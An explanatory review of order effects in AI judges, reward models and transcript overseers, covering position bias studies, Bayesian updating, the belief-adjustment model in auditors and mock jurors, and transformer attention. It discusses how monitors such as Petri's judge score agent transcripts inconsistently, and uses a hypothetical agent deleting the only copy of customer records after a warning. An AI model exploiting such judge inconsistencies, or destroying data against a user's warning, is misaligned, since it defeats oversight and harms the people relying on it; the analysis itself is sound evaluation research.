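# Order effects when AI judges and reward models assess long sequences of evidence

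## What an order effect is, and which AI judges could show one

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused by the order in which the judge sees the material, when the material stays the same. Psychologists have documented such effects in people. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic judgments differed depending on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first. Language models now make many similar judgments when they grade answers, review the work of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) and supply the scores used to train other models.

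In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested seven AI judges for order effects, using 98 actions that agents had proposed. They put each action into a packet with the policy the agent had to follow and the conversation so far, and each judge answered allow, block or ask the user. They then shuffled the parts of each packet without changing the content. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the steadier judges, gave conflicting decisions on 17 of the 98 actions, allowing each one in one order and blocking it in another. Across all seven judges, the share of actions with conflicting decisions ranged from 7% to 91%. Little of this is chance variation, since repeating a packet in the same order produced a different decision on at most 4 actions. Nobody had established the correct decisions, so the experiment measures only consistency. When a judge both allows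 and blocks the same action on the same evidence, one decision must be wrong, but the data don't identify which.

### The kinds of AI judge

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or give a verdict on material. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model with a written prompt. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists what goes into such a prompt: the criteria, the item to assess and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a result (a score, a label or a ranking), often with an explanation and sometimes with advice for improving the item. It may score one item alone, choose between two, or rank a whole list. These formats do not reliably agree. A judge can give one answer 5 points and another 4, and still prefer the second when it compares them directly.

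*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judges that work only from the material they are given and judges that gather more. A fixed-context judge maps an item and its context to a verdict, and the developer of the evaluation software sets the order of that material. An agentic judge opens files, reruns code or searches the web before it decides. Its choices partly determine the order of the evidence, and an early finding can influence what it looks for next. Two runs of an agentic judge may therefore differ in both the evidence and its order, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of order alone.

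Reward models are AI judges that developers use to train other models or to select among their outputs. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one response as a single text, and a final linear layer turns the model's internal representation of that text into one number, r. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked, assuming that a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. The difference r(a) − r(b) is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers a (the natural logarithm of the probability that they do divided by the probability that they don't), so raising r(a) by 0.69 doubles the odds.

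A generative reward model writes its judgment as text. It usually reads a prompt with two responses and produces a label, A or B, often after some paragraphs of reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, needs a number for each response. To get one, developers commonly pair the response with a reference response and take the probability that the reward model assigns to the new response's label. Either design can assess a finished answer as a whole or the intermediate steps of a solution. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the first kind an outcome reward model and the second a process reward model.

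The AI judges with the most to read are those that oversee transcripts, the time-ordered records of a conversation or of an agent's messages, actions and results. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, a testing tool in which one model puts another through simulated scenarios and a judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Interpreting Results*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, the judge scores each dimension of behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites numbered messages in its justifications. The judge also reads branches of the conversation that the auditing model abandoned, so the events it reads don't form a single sequence.

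AI judges differ in how much they see at once. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, the judge receives the instruction and the agent's trajectory, writes an analysis and ends with TRUE or FALSE. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing such judges, the judge assesses each step separately. It sees what the agent had seen at that point, but not later steps or its own earlier verdicts.

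### Three effects that share a name

The literature uses "order effect" and "position bias" loosely, and the words cover at least three things.

An **evidence-order effect** is a change in the judgment of a case when the same evidence is presented in a different order. The effect is called primacy if evidence has more influence when it comes early, and recency if it has more influence when it comes late. Bessis and colleagues tested for it with six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the model rated the defendant's guilt after reading them in one order or the other.

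A **candidate-order effect** occurs when a judge changes which of several answers it prefers after the answers swap places. In most papers on AI judges, "position bias" means this effect. It can be very large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the score of one pairwise reward model, RRM-7B, on an instruction-following test differed by 46.2 points between two orderings of the responses.

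In a **carry-over effect**, earlier cases influence the judgment of a later one. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, placed yes-or-no questions after a run of earlier questions in the same conversation, where the answers recorded as the judge's were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The next verdict shifted toward the majority answer by about five percentage points on average. Carry-over can also push a judgment away from earlier cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the outcomes and the facts of past cases separately and found that they influence a new decision in opposite directions. The facts produce a contrast effect, like the one in earlier work where documents received lower grades after highly relevant ones.

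Each kind of judge is open to some of these effects and closed to others, simply because of what enters its context.

| Judge | Evidence order | Candidate order | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, one item | Possible | No rival candidate | Only if cases share a conversation |
| Prompted model, several items | Possible within each item | Possible | Only if comparisons share a conversation |
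| Scalar reward model | Possible within the prompt and response | None between responses it scores separately | None between separate inputs |
| Generative reward model, pairwise | Possible within each response | Possible | Only if comparisons share a context |
| Overseer of one transcript | Possible, with the most material to reorder | No rival candidate | Only if it has judged other transcripts or steps in the same context |

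The scalar reward model is by design the best protected against order effects because it reads only one text, but position within that text can still matter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions among positions A to D and found statistically significant position bias in every reward model tested, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

Some experiments mix the effect of order on how a model weighs evidence with a preference for whichever candidate comes first. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments for both sides. Reversing the order of the parties together with their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The arguments are evidence and the parties are candidates for the verdict, so the reversal alone cannot separate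 the two effects.

"Recency bias" can also mean a preference for text with a recent date, which a judge could have without any order effect. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They labeled the responses in each pair "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", then swapped the labels while keeping the responses in the same order. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer label.

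### The Bayesian benchmark

To call an order effect an error, one needs a standard for what the judge should have done. Bayes' rule supplies it. Write the judge's belief in a conclusion H as odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence e has a likelihood ratio: how probable e is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. Suppose the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of H is known, one piece carries no information about the others. Then the final odds are the prior odds multiplied by all the likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

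log-odds after the evidence = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Let H be "the agent completed its task correctly", with prior odds of 1:1. A passing test has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a user's complaint has a ratio of 1/2. If the judge reads the test first, the odds rise to 4:1 and then fall to 2:1. If it reads the complaint first, they fall to 1:2 and then rise to 2:1. Either order gives H a probability of 2/3.

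| Order | Start | After the first piece | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then complaint | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Complaint, then test | 50% | 33% | 67% |

The intermediate probabilities differ between the two orders, and the same passing test adds 30 percentage points in one and 33 in the other. This is not an order effect, because the test changes the log-odds by the same amount in both orders, and how many percentage points that adds depends on the starting probability. It would be an order effect if the judge ended at 72% with the test last and 60% with the test first. The order gap is the score when the evidence for the conclusion comes last minus the score when it comes first, so in this example it would be +12 points. A positive gap means recency. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 should also end at the same mark in either order, since equal beliefs should yield equal marks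 on any scale.

Independence makes the sum simpler, but the total doesn't depend on order even when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose two reports come from a single run of a test. Whichever the judge reads second should count for almost nothing, because it repeats the first. Each report's weight then depends on its position, but the total doesn't, because the probability of seeing both reports is the same whichever one the judge considers first. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) contains a formal proof that any two Bayesian updates commute, so an ordinary Bayesian model cannot produce order effects.

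Researchers have begun to test language models against this standard. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 experimental results, and recorded how much each result changed the model's log-odds. It measured these changes in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this scale, the passing test above is about +6 decibans and the complaint about −3. One of the trained models outputs a single number instead of text, as a scalar reward model does, and it showed a primacy bias of about 1 deciban. A shift of that size would move the 67% in the example to about 72%. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, reached the same final state from a fixed set of observations in any order, while a language model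 could reach different final states depending on the order.

Order can matter under Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes that the judge learns each piece of evidence for certain, whereas Jeffrey conditionalization lets an experience set a new probability for the evidence. If a glance at one blurry screenshot sets the chance that a test passed at 70% and a glance at a second sets it at 40%, the later figure replaces the earlier one, so the order of the glances affects the result. *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) recounts the philosopher Marc Lange's argument that this is not a defect, because reversing the probabilities does not amount to reversing the experiences behind them. The exception matters less for an AI judge reading fixed text, because both screenshots are still in its context when it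 decides and it can weigh them together.

### When order should matter

The benchmark applies to exchangeable evidence, which has the same meaning and bearing whatever order the judge reads it in. Results from separate tests are usually exchangeable, as are reports from witnesses who never spoke to each other, but much of a transcript is not.

If a user warns an agent that a folder holds the only copy of some customer records and the agent then deletes the folder, the agent ignored the warning. If the deletion comes first, the agent may have made an honest mistake. Transcripts of the two cases contain the same sentences but describe different conduct, so a judge that scored them alike would be missing something. Similarly, an agent that breaks a configuration file and then restores it leaves a working system, while the same two actions in reverse order leave a broken one. The meaning of a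 retraction also depends on its position. "Ignore the last figure I gave you" withdraws whichever figure precedes it, so moving the sentence changes which claim still stands.

How much the order of evidence should matter to a judge depends on what it assesses. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, notes that judging an agent's final output depends only on the end state, whereas judging its trajectory depends on the path. Its judge has to decide for each step whether the subgoal was feasible at that moment, which requires knowing what came before.

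In all these cases, what matters is the order in which things happened. The order in which the judge reads about them is a separate variable, although the two coincide in an ordinary transcript. If two log entries are stamped 14:02 and 14:05, swapping them on the page doesn't change the history they describe, so it should not change the judge's score. Without the timestamps, the same swap would change the order in which the events appear to have happened. Bounite and Iklassov shuffled only the labelled parts of each packet and left the turns of the conversation in place, because they considered the order of the turns part of the content. If an experimenter shuffles the turns and the score changes, that alone doesn't show a bias, because a careful judge might have changed its score too.

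## The belief-adjustment model and its tests on people

For exchangeable evidence, Bayes' rule gives the same answer in every order, but people's answers often depend on the order. In some experiments they give too much weight to early evidence (primacy), and in others to late evidence (recency). In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a single model to explain when each happens. In their model, a person starts with an opinion, the anchor, and adjusts it up or down after reading a piece of evidence. The adjusted opinion is then the anchor for the next piece. Whether this produces primacy, recency or neither depends on how the person rates the evidence, when they have to give an opinion, how complex the task is and how long the series is.

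Accounting researchers have done much of the testing, because auditors collect evidence piece by piece and revise their opinions as they go. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed these studies and found that some results conflicted. Most studies had varied one factor at a time, which reveals little about how factors interact.

### Updating after each piece

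When a person gives an opinion after every piece of evidence, the model is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the strength of the person's belief after k pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S₀ is their belief before they have read any. The term s(xₖ) is their own rating of piece k. R is the reference point against which they rate it, and the weight wₖ, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the belief moves.

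Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished two ways of encoding evidence that differ in R. In *evaluation*, the person asks whether each piece supports or undermines a claim, such as "the defendant is guilty". Ratings run from −1 to +1 and R stays at 0, so supporting evidence always raises belief and opposing evidence always lowers it. In *estimation*, the person places something on a scale, such as how honest a colleague is. Ratings run from 0 to 1 and R is the current belief, Sₖ₋₁, so each piece moves the estimate toward its rating.

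The weight follows a contrast rule:

- if the evidence is negative (s(xₖ) ≤ R), wₖ = αSₖ₋₁
- if the evidence is positive (s(xₖ) > R), wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁)

Here α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Negative evidence lowers a belief more when the belief is strong, and positive evidence raises it more when it is weak. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, attribute this contrast to salience, because evidence that clashes with what someone already believes is surprising and so gets more attention.

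Suppose a person evaluates a claim with α = β = 1 and S₀ = 0.5. They rate one piece of evidence +0.6 and the other −0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first piece | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the positive piece has a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.30. This raises belief to 0.80, so the negative piece has a weight of 0.8 and subtracts 0.48, leaving belief at 0.32. The second row reverses the order, and belief ends at 0.68. The order gap is 0.68 − 0.32 = +0.36, a large recency effect from two pieces that the person considers equally strong.

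A Bayesian would end at 0.50 both times. Moving from 0.50 to 0.80 on the positive piece implies a likelihood ratio of 4, and moving from 0.50 to 0.20 on the negative piece implies 1/4, so the two cancel. The models differ even more when belief is close to certain. The negative piece lowers a Bayesian's belief only from 0.99 to 0.96, but under the contrast rule, its rating of −0.6 lowers the same belief to 0.40.

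The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. Let p be β times the rating of the positive piece, and let n be α times the size of the negative rating. A positive piece multiplies the distance between belief and certainty, 1 − S, by 1 − p. A negative piece multiplies S itself by 1 − n. Working through both orders gives

order gap = p × n

whatever the starting belief. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two pieces half as strong would give a gap of only 0.09.

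If both pieces are positive, or both negative, their order does not affect the final belief. For example, ratings of +0.6 and +0.2 shrink the distance to certainty from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, leaving a belief of 0.84 in either order. In evaluation, recency therefore requires both positive and negative evidence, and it should grow as the pieces move further apart in strength.

Auditing researchers examined the first of these predictions early, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990). The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) bear on both. Some compared different people who read the evidence in different orders, and others compared the same people's judgments across orders. Inconsistent evidence produced recency in both designs, and the effect was larger when the pieces were further apart in subjective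 value. It remained significant after participants were trained to understand the task. The finding about distance is good support for the contrast rule because it follows specifically from that rule, and a general tendency to forget early evidence would not obviously produce it.

### When R isn't zero

Estimation can produce recency even if all the evidence points the same way. With α = β = 1 and S₀ = 0.5, suppose a person reads a piece rated 0.9 and then one rated 0.6. Their estimate rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.63, because the second piece is rated below their current estimate, though above their initial one. In reverse order, the estimate rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. Researchers testing for order effects with consistent evidence therefore have to know whether people are evaluating or estimating.

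Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, compared the evaluation and estimation versions of the model in a game about sticks. Participants judged whether the average length of five hidden sticks was more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants each chose one stick to show them. One contestant would win money if the participant decided on "longer", and the other if the participant decided on "shorter". The evaluation version fitted the judgments better, as expected for a question about a single claim. The judgments also showed clear recency. When the contestants showed equally strong evidence for opposite sides, participants leaned toward the side supported by the stick they saw second.

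Another result from the game is harder for the basic model to explain. Many participants expected each contestant to lead with their strongest evidence. In the original sample, when the contestant arguing for "longer" showed these participants a 6-inch stick, their average rating was 37.5 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers meant "longer". Evidence slightly in favour of the claim had lowered their belief in it, which can't happen in the model when R = 0.

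A variant of the model accounts for this by raising the reference point, R, so that evidence counts in favour only if it reaches a minimum strength. If R is 0.3, a piece rated +0.1 acts as negative evidence. Barnett and his co-authors prefer a different explanation, in which the participant considers why the contestant chose that stick. Someone with a 9-inch stick would have shown it, so a 6-inch stick suggests that the rest are short. On this account, participants are reasoning sensibly about a biased source. The distinction matters for order experiments with arguments from two advocates, because a weak closing argument may lower belief for reasons unrelated to its position.

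### One judgment at the end

If a person reads everything before giving an opinion, the model becomes

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ[s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

The person forms one combined rating of all the evidence and adjusts their starting belief once. Order can affect the final belief only through how they combine the pieces. If they give equal weight to two pieces rated +0.6 and −0.6, the average is 0 and belief stays at 0.50 in either order. If the first piece counts twice as much as the second, the average is +0.2 when the positive piece comes first and −0.2 when the negative piece does. Belief then ends at 0.60 or 0.40, a primacy effect with an order gap of −0.20.

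Older experiments on how people form impressions suggest that the first piece of evidence counts for more because attention fades. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) summarises a series of experiments in which participants read lists of words describing a person's character. Primacy was generally to be expected only when participants gave a single rating at the end. When they had to rate the person after each word, recall the words or simply pronounce them, recency appeared instead. Pronouncing a word adds no information about the person, but it forces the reader to attend to the later words as well as the early ones.

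Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguished when people form an opinion from when they report it. They called a task complex if each piece of evidence contains a lot of information or the subject is unfamiliar. They argued that people can't hold all of this in memory until the end, so they update their opinion as they read, even if nobody asks for it until they finish. They therefore expected complex tasks to produce recency in both response modes.

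The model needs a further assumption for long series. If sensitivity to evidence stayed constant, recency would persist however long the series, since every opposing piece shrinks the effect of those before it. Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that α and β decline as people read on, because they tire or because each new piece is a smaller part of what they have seen. In the earlier example, if both sensitivities fall from 1 to 0.25 by the second piece, the results swap, and belief ends at 0.68 with the positive piece first and 0.32 with it last. If they fall only to 0.625, order has no effect, and with a smaller decline some recency remains.

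These assumptions give the predictions below for mixed evidence, where a short series has up to 12 pieces and a long one has 17 or more.

| Series | Task | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple | Pushed toward primacy | Pushed toward primacy |
| Long | Complex | Pushed toward primacy | Pushed toward primacy |

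The model's predictions for long series are the least precise, because a push toward primacy may weaken recency without reversing it. Finding recency in a long series is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is wrong or the push was too small. The predictions for short series are much easier to test, particularly the difference between simple and complex tasks when people give their judgment only at the end of the sequence.

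### Auditors and investors

In the usual auditing experiment, all participants read the same favourable and unfavourable evidence about a company, but half read the favourable evidence first and half read it last. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors considered whether a company's internal controls could prevent material errors. Each read two positive and two negative pieces of evidence and revised their opinion after each one. The later evidence had more influence, as the model predicts when people judge a short, complex series step by step.

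That result is typical. *Order Effects And The Audit Materiality Revision Choice* (Brown, 2009) lists recency in judgments about payroll, accounts receivable, overstated assets, inventory write-downs and whether a company could stay in business. Studies in taxation, government auditing and experimental asset markets found it too. In at least one exception, Anderson and Maletta (1999) found primacy when auditors believed that the risk of error was low, because they failed to take in positive evidence that arrived late. The primacy disappeared when the risk was high. This looks like the fading attention that Hogarth and Einhorn expected in long series, though here it seems to have occurred because auditors saw little reason to be careful.

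Brown tried to produce the same contrast with a different decision. Auditors who had finished examining a fictitious client had to say how likely they were to raise the materiality threshold, the size at which an error in the accounts starts to matter. They read two blocks of three items in favour of raising it and two blocks against, in one order or the other, and software made them give each judgment before moving on. Brown expected primacy at low risk and recency at high risk, but both the least and the most experienced auditors showed recency at both levels of risk.

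The effect was strongest in managers and partners, the group in which Brown had expected experience to remove it. Earlier studies disagreed about the role of experience. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced recency, while two other studies that Brown cites found that it increased recency. Task difficulty may explain the disagreement, since experience seems to help less when auditors have to combine a lot of information. But the studies also used different decisions and defined experience differently, so the disagreement may have other causes.

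Koch and his co-authors tested both response modes with 253 experienced auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in Germany. The auditors judged whether a company could stay in business as a going concern. In one experiment, they received the evidence in sequence and updated their opinions at each step. In the other, they had all the evidence at once and the task was complex. Both experiments showed recency, as the model predicts. If end-of-sequence judgment simply led to primacy, the second experiment would have shown primacy instead.

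They also used a questionnaire to measure how sceptical each auditor was by temperament. In the step-by-step experiment, auditors who scored higher on the parts about examining evidence (a questioning mind, suspending judgment and searching for knowledge) overreacted less to contrasting evidence. When all the evidence was available together, more sceptical auditors put in more effort, and those who put in more effort showed less recency. This fits the idea that people update piecemeal to save effort. These findings are weaker evidence than the effect of order, because the researchers could randomly assign the order of the evidence but not the auditors' temperament.

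Results for investors fit the prediction for complex tasks less closely. Mita and Almilia (2019), in *Examining belief-adjustment model and investors overconfidence on investment decision making*, found recency when nonprofessional investors updated their judgments step by step. When the investors gave one judgment at the end, the order of good and bad news made no significant difference. Children also show recency when they update after each piece of evidence, more strongly at younger ages, but not when they answer once at the end.

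Robert Pinsker, who co-wrote the accounting review, tested long series on nonprofessional investors. Some of his experiments used 40 pieces of information, far more than the 17 at which Hogarth and Einhorn classify a series as long. He found recency in every condition, and in the 40-piece experiments it was stronger when investors received the information sequentially than when they saw it all together. He argues that investors who actively look for information keep paying attention, so their sensitivity to it doesn't decline as expected. That would reconcile his results with the equation, but it would also mean that length alone doesn't reliably predict the direction of the effect.

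### Judging guilt

Earlier studies of mock jurors had found both primacy and recency. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, suspected that differences in response mode might explain the conflict, so they compared the two modes on the same case. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose convictions for murdering her two infant sons were quashed in 2003. Participants read a neutral summary and four pieces of evidence from each side. Half saw the prosecution's evidence first and half saw the defence's, with the order within each side fixed.

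In the first study, 81 people gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every piece of evidence. The average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when it came first, an order gap of +0.19. Order also affected how many people chose a guilty verdict. In the belief-adjustment model, eight pieces with a strength of about 0.13 each could produce a gap of this size, so the individual pieces need not have been very persuasive.

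Another 78 people read each side's evidence as a set and gave a judgment after each set. The order of the two sides had no significant effect on the probability of guilt or the verdict. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency in this condition too, because the task was complex by their definition. It would also predict recency if participants treated each set as one large piece of evidence and updated after reading it, which the judgment between the sets might have encouraged.

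In a second study, Qiao and Lagnado combined the two modes by having 93 people judge the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set. The average probability of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with it first, which is not a significant difference. They concluded that recency depends on people processing the latest evidence piece by piece, since judging only the earlier evidence that way had not produced it.

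Qiao and Lagnado's second study found no significant order effect when people judged the evidence in sets, but this does not rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the order gap, calculated from the test statistic they report, runs from about −4 to +15 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero or not much smaller than the 19 points in the step-by-step condition. The first study provides better evidence that response mode matters, because a test of whether the effect of order differed between the two modes and across the stages of the task was significant (p = 0.005). It is still uncertain whether judging the evidence in sets removed recency or only reduced it.

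The conflict with the auditing results is also real but hard to interpret. Koch and his colleagues found recency when experienced auditors had all the evidence available in a complex task, and Qiao and Lagnado cite two legal studies that found recency in judgments given at the end. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their own case may not have been demanding enough to make people update piecemeal. Eight short items on a screen are much easier to keep in mind than a criminal trial. But this defence of the model needs a measure of complexity that researchers can apply before they see the result.

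Qiao and Lagnado's most puzzling result comes from comparing participants' judgments with Bayes' rule. At each stage, participants estimated how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado combined these estimates with the participant's previous probability of guilt to calculate what the next probability should be. In the step-by-step condition, the actual judgments did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any stage, yet the final judgments showed recency.

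People can appear to follow Bayes' rule at every step and still reach different final judgments when the same evidence comes in a different order. One explanation is that they rated a piece of evidence as more telling when it followed evidence for the other side. The Bayesian calculation takes those ratings as given, so it can't reveal a bias in them. Another explanation is that people departed from the rule at each step by amounts too small to detect individually, and the errors accumulated. There was some sign of this, since the actual and calculated judgments differed significantly across all the stages taken together.

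The results differed when participants judged a whole set of evidence at once. When the defence's evidence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average in the first study, compared with a calculated 0.63, and at 0.55 in the second, compared with 0.70. People may find it hard to estimate how probable four pieces of evidence are together, in which case the error is in the inputs to the calculation, not in the verdict.

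### Rival explanations

In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's *story model*, jurors connect the evidence into a causal story of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best, rather than keeping a running score. If they build the same story whichever side speaks first, swapping the sides should make little difference to their final judgment. Qiao and Lagnado's results for whole sets fit this account, although they did not design their studies to distinguish it from belief adjustment.

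The story model does predict a different kind of order effect. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors' decisions changed when evidence arrived in the order of the events instead of grouped by legal issue. Chronological order makes a story easier to build than grouping by issue, which breaks the story up. An experiment that only swaps the prosecution and defence cases keeps the order within each side the same, so it can miss this effect. Under the story model, final judgments might also depart from Bayes' rule because people may forget or play down facts that don't fit their story.

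*Sequential base-rate neglect* stays closer to Bayes' rule. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to what one believed before seeing new evidence. When people update repeatedly, each new opinion becomes the prior for the next step, so they discount earlier evidence again and again:

new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + log LR

where δ is between 0 and 1, and δ = 1 is Bayes' rule. Take δ = 0.5, a starting belief of 50% and two pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. Belief ends at 33% if the favourable piece comes first and 67% if it comes last. Those figures are almost identical to the 0.32 and 0.68 from the contrast rule, so an experiment with two equally strong, opposing pieces would struggle to tell the accounts apart.

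Base-rate neglect and the belief-adjustment model make different predictions when pieces of favourable evidence differ in strength. With likelihood ratios of 4 and 2, base-rate neglect leaves belief at 80% when the stronger piece comes first and 85% when it comes last. Under the belief-adjustment model's contrast rule in evaluation, the order of two favourable pieces doesn't matter. The predictions also differ when people make a single judgment at the end. Someone who neglects the base rate discounts their prior once and then adds up all the evidence, so order has no effect. The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy or recency, depending on complexity.

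Both step-by-step rules assume that a person's next belief depends only on their current belief and the new piece of evidence. In a study of how people learn from signals that arrive over time, the economist Sarnoff found violations of this assumption and traced them to participants processing the signals in aggregate. This finding counts against both rules as complete descriptions of how people update their beliefs.

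Order may instead change how people interpret the evidence. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers* describes simulations in which experienced officers interpreted the same information differently depending on its order. They showed primacy when they could explain away the latest information and recency when they couldn't. For example, an officer with good reason to think an aircraft is friendly might attribute a missing identification signal to faulty equipment. On this account, the direction of the effect depends on the content of the evidence rather than the number of pieces or the response mode. This would also explain how Qiao and Lagnado's participants could update consistently with their own ratings and still show recency.

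According to learning accounts, recency partly reflects uncertainty about the environment. Someone who doesn't know whether conditions are changing has some reason to favour newer information, and that reason should weaken as they learn how reliable each kind of evidence is. In one set of experiments with a simulated tactical task, recency appeared early in training and then faded.

In other experiments with similar tasks, order effects persisted. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the plane's route and its identification, and learned the correct answer after each trial. Across three experiments, this did not remove the order effects, and the results generally matched Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* reports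 order effects both in decisions made during training and in beliefs measured afterwards, when participants had learned most of the relevant frequencies correctly. Evidently, people who know how often each clue goes with each answer do not always combine the clues properly.

The accounts differ most in their predictions for the following cases.

| Account | Mixed evidence, step by step | Mixed evidence, one final judgment | Two favourable pieces of unequal strength, step by step |
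|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, evaluation (short series) | Recency | Primacy if simple, recency if complex | No order effect |
| Story model | No specific prediction | Little effect from swapping the sides, more from breaking up the story | No specific prediction |
| Sequential base-rate neglect | Recency | No order effect | Higher belief when the stronger piece is last |
| Reinterpretation | Primacy if people can explain away the latest piece, otherwise recency | Same as step by step | No specific prediction |
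| Learning | Recency that fades with practice | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |

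## How language models read early, middle and late text

The belief-adjustment model explains order effects by what a person does between one piece of evidence and the next. A language model that gives a single verdict on a transcript receives the whole text before it answers, so it could in principle treat every part alike, but its architecture and training both make that less likely.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then revises the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets tokens draw information from one another. The layer computes a query vector qᵢ for token i and a key vector kⱼ for every token j that token i can draw on. The better the two match, the more weight token j gets:

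Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (the sum of exp(qᵢ · k) over all the tokens that i can draw on)

The attention weights for token i add up to 1. The layer uses them to take a weighted average of information from the tokens that token i attends to, then adds the result to token i's existing vector. This addition, called the residual connection, preserves what the token already held. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the model's next word, which for a judge may be the verdict.

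A causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not have access to it in advance. If a user's warning comes before an agent deletes a folder, the vectors for the deletion can reflect the warning, but not the reverse. Swapping two pieces of evidence therefore changes which one the model reads in light of the other.

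### Why the first and last tokens gain influence

If each token in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the third token holds an equal mixture of all three after one layer. In the second layer it averages the three positions again, but half of the second position's content and a third of its own now come from the first token. The first token's share of the result is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. The first three rows below leave out residual connections.

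| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the first token's share approaches 100% exponentially as layers are added to a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, whatever the text is about.

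Trained models don't collapse onto the first token like this, and residual connections explain much of the difference. The last row of the table assumes that each layer keeps half of a token's old vector and takes the other half from attention. The last token then keeps a large share, the first still benefits from stacked layers, and the middle one gets the least. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shape for long texts and found it in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The same derivation gives a flat line for a single layer, so the mask favours early text only when layers stack.

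Positional encodings give more weight to late text. Attention compares the content of tokens but doesn't measure the distance between them, so designers add an encoding that does. ALiBi subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance, which multiplies the weight of a token d places back by e^(−md). RoPE, a popular alternative, rotates the query and key vectors by angles that grow with position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Wu and colleagues showed that the slowly rotating parts of these vectors, on which models seem to rely most, also lose weight with distance, but much more gently than under ALiBi.

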